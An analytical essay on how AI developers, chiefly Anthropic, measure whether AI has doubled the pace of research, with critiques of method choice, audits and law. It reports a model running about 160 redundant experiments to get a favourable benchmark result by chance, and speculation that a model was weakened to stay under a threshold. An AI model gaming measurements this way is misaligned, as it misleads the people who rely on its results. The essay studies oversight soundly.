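- Automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the rate of progress means making as much progress in one year as the old rate would have brought in two. In Anthropic's example, the effective computing power behind its models used to grow ninefold a year, so a doubled rate would be 81-fold growth a year.

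OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher threshold than Anthropic's. It requires a generational model improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's framework refers to AI progress "substantially accelerating" and gives no number. If a capability index used to rise by 15.5 points a year, Anthropic's threshold would be 31 points a year and OpenAI's about 78. Google DeepMind could see a result of 29 points a year and then decide whether the acceleration was substantial.

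OpenAI's condition also takes longer to confirm. Three months at five times the 2024 pace would bring 15 months' worth of 2024 progress before OpenAI had to conclude that it had crossed the threshold.

A dated forecast estimates when a capability will reach a fixed level. A test for acceleration instead compares two rates and gives a yes or a no, so a change of method that would move a forecast date by a few weeks can reverse the test's result. A faster past trend makes a forecast date earlier, but in this test it raises the baseline and makes acceleration harder to show.

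The words "observe or expect" put a forecast back into Anthropic's test. But the policy doesn't say how soon the doubling must come or how likely it must be. A strict reading would mean that a company expecting a doubling in 2030 has already met the condition, while a loose one would let the company wait until the doubling is almost certain.

### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic revised this threshold twice in under five months. Version 3.0 of the policy, from 24 February 2026, referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". According to Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1, which took effect on 2 April, specified the rate of capability improvement.

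Five days later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and reported that its technical staff estimated the model made them about four times as productive. That estimate was far above the threshold under the productivity reading. The timing looks convenient, but the original phrase was about AI progress, which fits the capability reading better. Doubled productivity would also be a poor sign of runaway progress, because research needs computing power as well as people.

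Version 3.4, from 8 July, settled that the threshold isn't crossed if AI speeds up research but something else slows it down enough to keep the overall pace unchanged. Suppose a company's models used to gain 16 points a year and would now gain only 8 without AI tools, but the tools bring the total back to 16. This doesn't count as crossing the threshold, even though AI has doubled the pace the company would otherwise have had. Anthropic argues that such a trend might continue unchanged, whereas the threshold is meant to identify the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement". A critic could answer that the company would already depend on AI for half its progress, and that the acceleration would appear as soon as the obstacle went away.

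Under version 3.4, progress must also reach double the fastest rate that Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. If progress sped up during 2024, as Ho and colleagues found, that rate is higher than the average for 2018 to 2024, so the threshold is harder to reach than one based on that average.

### The slope ratio

Anthropic introduced its measurement in the system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks published with its release. It adapted the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by adding its own benchmarks and calls the result the Anthropic ECI, or AECI. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and benchmarks link the internal scores to the external ones, so AECI scores aren't comparable with public ECI scores.

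To measure acceleration, Anthropic takes each model's best score and keeps only the Anthropic models that outscored every earlier Anthropic model. It chooses one of these as a breakpoint, fits one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later scores, and divides the later slope by the earlier one to get the slope ratio.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic repeated this with three breakpoints and reported ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* takes the ratios for two of the breakpoints from the card's chart. The third breakpoint gave a ratio between those two.

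| Breakpoint | Earlier slope | Later slope | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 points a year | 28.8 points a year | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 points a year | 67.4 points a year | 4.28 |

The earlier slope hardly changes. The later slope more than doubles, because a recent breakpoint leaves less time over which to spread the same jump. If a new model scores J points above an old trend of b points a year, and the breakpoint was T years earlier, the ratio is roughly

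1 + J / (b × T)

Suppose the jump is 5 points and the trend is 15.6 points a year. The ratio is then 1.87 if the breakpoint is Opus 4.5, released 134 days before Mythos Preview, and 2.92 if it is Opus 4.6, released 61 days before. Anthropic's ratio of 4.28 is higher than both, so the formula doesn't fully explain it. But a short interval can make a single good model look like a dramatic acceleration. If progress returned to the old slope after the jump, the ratio a year after the breakpoint would be 1.32.

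The later slope, starting from Opus 4.6, therefore depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview's score, which was imprecise because most of the benchmarks were too easy to show how capable the model was. Anthropic called the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, because a different reasonable selection could raise or lower the score. It reran the analysis without some benchmarks and models and concluded that the trend had bent upwards, but the size of the bend varied significantly.

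Analysts got different ratios even when they used the same breakpoint. The July 2026 test by Anterola and colleagues gave 2.66 from Opus 4.5, where Anthropic had 1.86, and 3.29 from Opus 4.6, where Anthropic had 4.28. Their figures imply an earlier slope of about 16.4 points a year, close to Anthropic's, so nearly all the disagreement is about the later slope. They drew a line between two scores, while Anthropic fitted a line. As a result, their ratio from Opus 4.5 exceeds a threshold of 2 and Anthropic's does not. They propose a threshold of 5 as a common minimum covering all three companies' wording, and companies may set stricter ones. A threshold of 5 is less sensitive to method, but Anthropic's models could improve four times as fast as before without reaching it.

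The estimate of the earlier slope also changed. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, released later in April, put the trend through Opus 4.6 at 13.6 points a year, according to a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. Dividing the later slope of 28.8 by 13.6 instead of 15.5 gives a ratio of 2.1. This isn't a corrected ratio, because Anthropic may have re-estimated the whole index in between, which would have changed the later slope as well. But it shows that a small change in the earlier slope can raise the ratio above 2.

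### Why Anthropic judged the threshold uncrossed

The slope ratio did not determine Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic uses it to rule acceleration out, because AI can't have doubled the pace of progress if the overall pace hasn't risen. If the pace has risen, someone must still find out why.

Anthropic judged that the threshold had not been crossed mainly because its staff had used Mythos Preview extensively and it did not seem close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, made this judgement after talking to employees and observing their work. Anthropic admitted that outsiders would find it hard to see the basis for the judgement.

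The system card gives examples of the model's weaknesses. When a user asked for a technical tutorial, the model made four factual errors, and errors remained after the user asked it twice to check its facts. In another case, after it had finished speeding up a piece of code, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a favourable measurement by chance. These examples show poor judgement, which matters in research, but Anthropic selected them to illustrate a conclusion it had already reached.

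Earlier system cards had used models' failures on a set of research tasks as evidence that they couldn't speed up AI research much. Mythos Preview outperformed top humans on all of these tasks, so formal tests could no longer provide that evidence. In an outside test, it rediscovered four of five key insights from unpublished machine-learning work, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to reach the same insights, but they thought the task was unusually easy for AI because the model could check its progress quickly.

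Anthropic also surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. For the previous model, such numbers fell after Anthropic discussed the question with respondents. Anthropic suspected they would fall again, but it didn't hold the discussion this time.

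A month after the system card appeared, METR found similar evidence weak in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. METR said the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence.

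The April system card addressed acceleration without full automation. Anthropic thought it unlikely because so many talented people and so much computing power already go into improving models. It expected that doubling the pace of progress would require AI that could replace at least many senior researchers or that had extreme skill in some area central to AI research, which staff would notice.

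To explain why the trend had bent, Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, who said they had made them without significant help from AI. If that's right, the policy's second condition isn't met, whatever the slope ratio is. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could share least, because the advances were commercially sensitive. Outside reviewers saw more details. Forecasting AI Futures says Anthropic probably also used more computing power to train the model, which could have produced a temporary jump.

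Several early reports credited Mythos Preview with major research contributions. Anthropic followed up each one and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or that the model had reliably carried out a human's plan. Anthropic acknowledged that checking only the positive claims introduced some selection bias. Uneven checking of this kind can bias an honest forecast. In this case, an important contribution that a researcher failed to notice would not have been followed up.

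### From faster researchers to faster progress

Anthropic estimated that the fourfold productivity gain its staff reported would have to be about ten times larger to double the pace of AI progress. The fourfold figure came from an informal Slack poll, according to Forecasting AI Futures. Staff chose from a list of options, and an example in the question may have influenced their answers.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes the estimate. It assumes that algorithmic progress depends on how fast researchers work (S) and on the computing power available for experiments (C):

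algorithmic progress = S^0.55 × C^0.45

Algorithms account for about two thirds of overall progress, and growth in training compute accounts for the rest. If researchers work S times as fast and compute doesn't change, then

overall progress = (2/3) × S^0.55 + 1/3

With S at 4, progress is about 1.75 times as fast, just short of Anthropic's threshold. Doubling the pace of progress takes an S of 5.3, not 40. But the exponent is uncertain, and Redwood Research considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows the results of Redwood's formula across that range.

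| Exponent on researchers' speed | Progress when researchers work 4 times as fast | Speed-up needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 21 times |
| 0.55 | 1.8 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 3.7 times |

Anthropic's figure of about 40 requires an exponent of 0.25, slightly outside the range. Anthropic may have had good reasons for such a low value, but it published no calculation. It may also have meant something looser by productivity, since people who say in a quick poll that they are four times as productive don't necessarily get four times as much research done.

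Redwood Research doubted the fourfold gain too. Its best guess was that AI made Anthropic's researchers about 1.55 times as fast, which by its formula speeds up overall progress by less than 20%. It therefore disagreed with Anthropic's reasoning but did not dispute the conclusion that AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress.

Redwood Research had a stronger objection to another of Anthropic's arguments. The bend in the trend reflected work done before Mythos Preview existed, so Anthropic reasoned that any help from AI must have come from earlier models, not the one it was assessing. Redwood calls this backward, because if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, a stronger one should cause an even larger one. The objection is particularly damaging under a policy that counts what the company expects. But it applies only if AI caused some of the bend, and Anthropic had separate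 evidence that it didn't.

### From April to November

Evidence from later in April supported Anthropic's caution about the trend. Opus 4.7 scored only 1.0 point above the old line, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. The slope ratio did not include Opus 4.7 because it did not set a new record.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, described the acceleration of research as in line with current trends. Estimates rose quickly in later cards. Zvi and Infobae report the figures for Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

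| Source of estimate | Recent pace relative to earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview card, April | 1.86 to 4.28 |
| Opus 5.5 card, September | at least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 card, autumn | 1.7 |
| METR, 5 November | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Mythos 5.2 card, 9 November | 1.88 (95% interval 1.62 to 2.28) |

METR measured the change from October 2025, shortly before Anthropic released Opus 4.5. Its result is close to the 1.86 that Anthropic got using that model as the breakpoint, and much lower than 4.28. With more models in the later period, the lower end of the April range seems to describe the pace better.

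METR's findings gave less support to Anthropic's other reasons. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Yet Anthropic's researchers told METR that they used the models mainly as assistants, not as replacements. If METR is right, AI nearly doubled the pace of progress without replacing many senior researchers. In April, Anthropic had considered that combination unlikely.

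The threshold also depends on what counts as a doubling due to AI. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone would bring it to about 1.7 times. At that 80% share, the total would have to reach 2.25 times the old pace for AI's contribution alone to double it. But the policy's wording only requires that AI plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling, so the threshold would be 2.

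The public can't check most of this because, as METR disclosed, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify but argued that revealing what drove the speed-up would help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That concern is reasonable, but a company would give the same explanation for redacting embarrassing evidence.

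One disclosure suggests that the public version of a judgement was firmer than the private one. In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both versions concerned the same quantity, so the discrepancy can't be due to a difference in what Anthropic was measuring. However, Anthropic did show the private version to METR, and outsiders know about it only for that reason.

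Zvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from METR's November report and Anthropic's policy that the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold. Four days after METR published the report, Anthropic announced a new model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In the model's system card, Anthropic still judged that it had not crossed the threshold. In the company's analysis, 32 of 100 re-estimates put the pace of progress at double or more. Zvi objects in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that this result can't rule out a crossing. Anthropic could equally say that the result doesn't show one, because the policy doesn't specify who has the burden of proof.

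The next day, Anthropic updated its stock market prospectus to say that it had met the threshold. According to Zvi, who quotes the filing, the company decided this "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". This is a rare example of a developer declaring that it has met a threshold because of a forecast rather than what it had observed from existing models. But the filing gives no date for the expected doubling, and outsiders can't tell what changed Anthropic's mind or when. Five months earlier, the company had published *When AI builds itself*, which predicted faster progress.

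### Whether the method served the company

Anthropic made its declaration 217 days after it announced Mythos Preview. The developer in the running example needs 180 days to build its safeguard, so a 217-day delay would give it enough time to finish.

Anthropic's test could easily be read as a case of specification searching. The company introduced the measurement alongside the model it judged, so readers can't know whether it chose the method before seeing the scores. Two of the breakpoints gave results on opposite sides of the threshold, and the company used other grounds to decide whether the threshold had been crossed. Its own staff conducted the interviews, assessed the model's weaknesses and estimated how productivity affects progress, and each of these judgements favoured the conclusion that the threshold had not been crossed.

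However, Anthropic reported the whole range, including the high figure of 4.28, which a company searching for a low number would not normally do. It also said it had less confidence in its decision than for any earlier model. Its private index showed more acceleration than outside estimates based on public data, so using the public index alone would have made its case much easier. Naam converted Mythos Preview's score to the public scale and got a less impressive result, though Forecasting AI Futures suspects errors in the conversion. Anthropic also counted only record-setting models, which excluded Opus 4.7, a model that would have lowered the later slope.

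The company may also have had little to gain from putting off the declaration. Its policy's plan for this threshold consists of security research, detailed logs of AI development, tests of its models' values and externally reviewed Risk Reports, and Anthropic had already launched the security projects by April. It promises to delay development only in some situations, such as when it has a significant lead over its competitors and can't make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. A declaration in April would therefore not have forced it to stop training models, although it would have brought scrutiny and perhaps pressure to slow down.

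Zvi thinks it is plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened Mythos 5.2 at AI research to keep its score under the threshold, because METR tested an earlier version that was better at this work. Developers change models before release for many reasons, and no public evidence shows that Anthropic changed this one to avoid the threshold, or that it chose any part of its method because of the result it produced.

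The estimate of 4.28 would probably have been the wrong basis for a decision in April. It came from a two-month interval and one imprecise score, and within days Opus 4.7 scored near the old trend. The estimate of 1.86 was better but too close to 2 to be decisive, and the decision depended on Anthropic's view of what had caused the acceleration. A baseline fixed in advance would have avoided the argument about breakpoints, but Anthropic would still have decided for itself how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

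## Rules that limit the choice of method

Anthropic said this conflict of interest was one reason it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher capability threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. The new policy weakened that incentive partly by dropping the implied promise to pause, which also removed some protection. Other remedies keep the safeguard and limit how the developer makes its forecast.

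### Fixing the method in advance

A developer can write down its forecasting method before it sees the results, as medical researchers do for drug trials. In the running example, the plan would have to state:

- the threshold and the success rate (167 hours at 50%)
- the edition of METR's tasks and the models that count
- the curve, the fitting window and the way of estimating each horizon
- the lead time and the probability cut-off at which work starts
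- the dates on which the developer will rerun the forecast
- what the developer will do if a test saturates or someone finds an error

A good check is whether two analysts with the same plan and data would get the same start date. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), which concerns policies chosen from experimental data, advises researchers to fix both the estimator and the decision rule before collecting data. If the developer fixed the trend but left the cut-off open, it could still start work any time between day 125 and day 509. Under the clinical-trial guidance quoted in *How to design a pre-specified statistical analysis approach to limit p-hacking* (2019), researchers should also explain beforehand how preliminary results might change their model.

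*Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans* (Kasy and Spiess, 2022) explains why a decision-maker might want a pre-analysis plan. Someone who analyzes data for her own decision doesn't need one, because she has no reason to mislead herself. But suppose a drug company chooses which trial results to show a regulator. It can't lie about a result but can withhold one, and the regulator can't tell a withheld result from one that never existed.

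In one example, a trial has two sites, and the regulator wants at most a 5% chance of approving a useless drug. If the regulator treats whatever it receives as the full record, a company with both results can report either one alone or the two combined, whichever looks best. This raises a useless drug's chance of approval to about 11%. If the regulator instead required both results, most good drugs would fail, because one site produces a result 90% of the time and the other only 50%, so both results would exist only 45% of the time.

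A plan made in advance avoids this dilemma. The company chooses a test with a 5% error rate before seeing the data, using what it knows about which sites are likely to deliver. The regulator then applies that test and assumes the worst about any result the company doesn't report, so the company can't gain by withholding one.

A regulator could handle capability forecasts the same way. Suppose the developer's plan promises to use the median of three forecast dates: 17 June 2027 from METR's standard estimate, 24 August from a shared slope and 22 September from the private tasks. The median is 24 August. If the developer withheld the June date and the regulator used only the other two, the median would move to about 7 September. If the regulator instead assumed the missing date was the earliest of the three, the median would stay at 24 August.

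Asking the developer for its honest opinion would be simpler but is unlikely to work. *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* (2026) considers an expert who has one of two possible private stakes in a decision and could hold any belief under either. It proves that a rule relying only on the expert's stated belief can keep the expert honest only by ignoring that belief. A regulator therefore needs more than a stated date, such as data it can check.

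An important difference from drug trials is that Kasy and Spiess's analyst commits before she sees the data, whereas much of the data on AI progress is already public. In March 2026, a developer could have calculated the crossing date for each of METR's January doubling times and then committed to the doubling time since 2019, which gives 21 February 2028. A plan stops a developer from switching methods later, but not from choosing a convenient one at the start. It constrains the developer more if it also covers later thresholds, because the developer can't know which method will suit it best in two years.

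Fixed methods also go out of date. Within weeks of the running example's forecast, the time horizon on its trend passed the 16-hour limit of METR's tasks, and METR had just corrected a mistake in its estimates. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to make it possible to replace metrics as well as update threshold values. A plan can't realistically cover every eventuality. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) mentions a case in which researchers needed ten further plans, running to 368 pages, to study new outcomes after collecting more data.

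The same paper considers researchers who report the result of their planned analysis and add the result they now think is better. A developer could likewise run its old and new methods side by side and publish both dates. After METR's March correction, the developer would have published a date as early as 6 May 2027 from the old estimate and 17 June from the new one. To keep corrections from becoming an easy way to delay, the developer could act on the earlier date until an outside reviewer confirmed the change. At the earlier example's $20 million a month, starting 42 days early would cost about $28 million.

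A developer that publishes the dates from both the old and new methods can still check early dates more closely than late ones, so the forecast could drift later even if every correction is genuine. Developers also can't run both methods once the old test has saturated. The plan could then keep the last reliable date in force until enough models have scores on both tests to link the two.

### Fixing the baseline

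A test for accelerating progress needs a baseline as well as a method. Anterola and colleagues argue that the baseline should come from a fixed period. If it moves with the data, steady acceleration raises the baseline too, and the test may never detect a break in the trend.

In this invented series, an index gains 50% more points each year than the year before.

| Year | Points gained | Ratio to previous year | Ratio to year 1 |
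|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | – | 1.0 |
| 2 | 15.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 33.8 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 50.6 | 1.5 | 5.1 |

With a threshold of 2, a developer that used year 1 as its baseline would detect the crossing in year 3, but one that compared each year with the year before would never detect it, even after progress had become five times as fast.

A fixed baseline doesn't drift, but someone must still choose the period it covers, and the choice can make a large difference. Ho and colleagues estimated separate slopes for the periods before and after April 2024. Double the baseline pace would be 0.70 units a year with the earlier slope and 1.38 with the later one.

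The baseline also affects comparisons between companies. Anterola and colleagues calculate that doubling the pace for a year and quintupling it for three months both produce one extra year of progress. By that measure, Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds are equivalent only if the two companies' baselines have the same slope.

The slope can change even when the period is fixed, because adding benchmarks to an index can change old scores as well as new ones. Better software around the models or more computing power during tests can have the same effect. A developer should recalculate both slopes on the same edition of the index and publish the old ratio next to the new one.

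A fixed baseline can't adapt to a lasting change. If larger training runs permanently doubled the pace of progress, the ratio would stay above a test threshold of 2 for good, even if AI had contributed nothing to the speedup. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress may merit extra safety measures whatever its cause, because biological and cyber risks would also arrive sooner. This is a good argument for having a safeguard, but one designed for runaway automated research might not be the right one.

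### Acting on the earliest date or the median

A rule could require the developer to report the forecasts from every defensible specification, as in a multiverse analysis, instead of using one fixed method, and to act on the earliest date forecast. The developer would then gain nothing by adding specifications that forecast later dates.

However, the earliest date moves earlier as forecasts are added, even if every forecast is unbiased. Suppose models will cross the threshold in 12 months and the safeguard takes six months to build. Each forecast is right on average, with a standard deviation of four months, and the developer starts work now if any forecast puts the crossing within six months. The table shows the chance that the developer starts six months too early.

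| Forecasts on the list | False alarm if forecasts are independent | False alarm if their correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7% |
| 5 | 29% | 21% |
| 10 | 50% | 31% |
| 20 | 75% | 41% |
| 48 | 96% | 54% |

At $20 million a month, each false alarm costs $120 million. That may be a reasonable price, but the length of the list is a poor way to decide how cautious to be. The rule also discourages research into forecasting, because a new method can only bring the developer's deadline forward.

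The median is much steadier, and with five independent forecasts it would cause a false alarm only 0.3% of the time. But a developer can move the median later by adding weak methods that forecast late dates. As a compromise, the developer could act on a fixed percentile, such as the fourth-earliest of 20 forecast dates, so that no single odd method decides the outcome.

Under all of these rules, the developer chooses the list of methods instead of the forecast. Suppose the list contains METR's three January doubling times, and the developer drops the fastest for the statistically respectable reason that it covers too short a period. The earliest date then moves 160 days later, to 17 June 2027. The median date moves 124 days later, to 19 October, so using the median gives only slightly more protection against removing a method from a short list.

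Someone other than the developer should therefore choose the list of forecasting methods before the next scores arrive. That person would also have to decide how to weight methods that are nearly the same, since five versions of one trend shouldn't count as five independent forecasts.

### Outside review

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its own safety framework, from adequacy reviews, which check whether the framework is good enough. If a framework lets the developer choose its forecasting method, any defensible forecast complies. A compliance review therefore does little to limit the choice of method unless the framework specifies one. Anthropic's annual outside review is narrower still. According to Williams and Freund, it covers only the company's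 main procedural commitments.

Brundage and colleagues propose a more demanding system, in which auditors could set their own metrics and criteria instead of only checking the company's. An auditor could then rerun a forecast with a different curve. The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the second gives auditors more non-public information, with less reliance on the company's claims. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels aren't yet feasible. Audit conclusions would also lapse when their assumptions failed, which could happen to an approved forecast if a new model scored far above the predicted trend.

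To rerun a forecast, a reviewer needs the scores and dates of the developer's models, including unreleased ones, and the code that calculates the crossing date from them. To judge whether the developer searched for a method that gave a late date, the reviewer also needs the specifications it tried and dropped, and a record of who asked for changes. An automatic log of every run would make dropped forecasts harder to hide, but it would miss methods that an analyst rejected without running them.

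A reviewer with the data can check the developer's forecast by running its own list of methods. If the developer's forecast date is later than 19 of the reviewer's 20 dates, the developer has to defend its method, whatever its motives were. The reviewer also chooses which methods to include, so it should publish its list before seeing the developer's forecast.

Reviewers have conflicts of interest too. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviewers want to keep large clients, especially when there are few, and that a small reviewing firm may depend on one client for much of its revenue. A reviewer may also sell the same company consulting or model evaluations. Concern for their reputation gives reviewers a reason to be impartial, because companies tend to want auditors whom outsiders respect.

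These conflicts are hard to avoid because few organizations have the necessary skills. Homewood and colleagues rate the four biggest accounting firms high on experience with compliance reviews but low on AI expertise. They rate evaluation organizations such as METR the other way round. They suggest combining the two, although splitting the work can make it unclear who is responsible for the conclusion.

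Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. They also recommend work on making auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The Gujarat trial gives some support to changing how auditors are selected and paid.

Outside review also takes staff time and can leak secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Employees may withhold information from reviewers because they fear retaliation or have a financial stake in the company. Forecasts based on public scores avoid most of these problems, so a developer could let outsiders check those freely and give a few reviewers access to its internal data.

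### The legal position in December 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to addressing forecasts that developers choose for convenience. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), forbids developers of the most advanced models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how the developers manage that risk. It exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

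A published forecast of when models will cross a dangerous threshold could well count as a statement about catastrophic risk. If the developer describes its method honestly, the date is probably not false. It could still mislead, for example if the developer called June 2028 its best estimate without mentioning that nine of its ten forecasts gave earlier dates.

The developer could then rely on the exemption, which requires both good faith and reasonableness. A defensible method would usually count as reasonable. A developer that chose the method because it gave a late date might not meet the good-faith requirement, but the state would need evidence of its motive, such as an email asking for the latest date the company could defend. An analyst who sincerely preferred a slow trend, or who checked early dates more carefully than late ones, would probably have acted in good faith. On this reading,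 the law covers deliberate manipulation that leaves evidence but probably not most forecasts that merely suit the developer, though a court could read it more broadly.

According to the California Assembly's analysis, amendments to the original bill added the exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In the incentive model, delay gains a developer $20 million a month, so a $1 million fine cancels the gain from a day and a half of delay. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty and that private parties can't sue over noncompliance.

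The law's rules on safety frameworks may be more useful. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the framework specifies a forecasting method, the state can penalise the developer for departing from that method without having to show that any statement was misleading. The developer may change the method, but it must publish any material change and its justification within 30 days. However, the law doesn't require a framework to include a forecast, so cautious lawyers might advise leaving the method out.

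Evidence of discarded forecasts could also come from staff. SB 53 protects employees who assess the risk of critical safety incidents when they report violations to the authorities. Those violations can include false or misleading statements about a company's framework, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years, but the law doesn't require it to keep drafts.

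The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 has no mechanism for verifying that companies keep their commitments and doesn't require them to reduce the risks they find. The LessWrong page *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* raises the concern that the law's ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. For example, a developer could avoid being accused of publishing a misleading forecast date by not publishing one.

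Bommasani and colleagues reported that, in June 2025, legislators in Illinois and New York were considering bills that included annual third-party audits. Such audits could supply the verification that ARI finds missing in California, but they would limit the choice of forecasting method only if auditors could judge whether the method was adequate. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it doesn't yet bind anyone in December 2026. Williams and Freund describe companies' own frameworks as a foundation for the RAISE Act, SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, and a law that builds on a company's framework can leave the choice of method to the company.

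The EU has the strongest penalties. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's original timetable gave the Commission this power from 2 August 2026. For a developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, more than the developer in the incentive model would gain from six years of delay.

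The fines cover incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information, whether the provider was dishonest or negligent. If the AI Office asked a developer for every forecast it had considered and received only the one with the latest date, the Office wouldn't have to prove bad faith to impose a fine. But the Office would have to request the forecasts first, and a developer that handed them all over could still defend relying on the one with the latest date.
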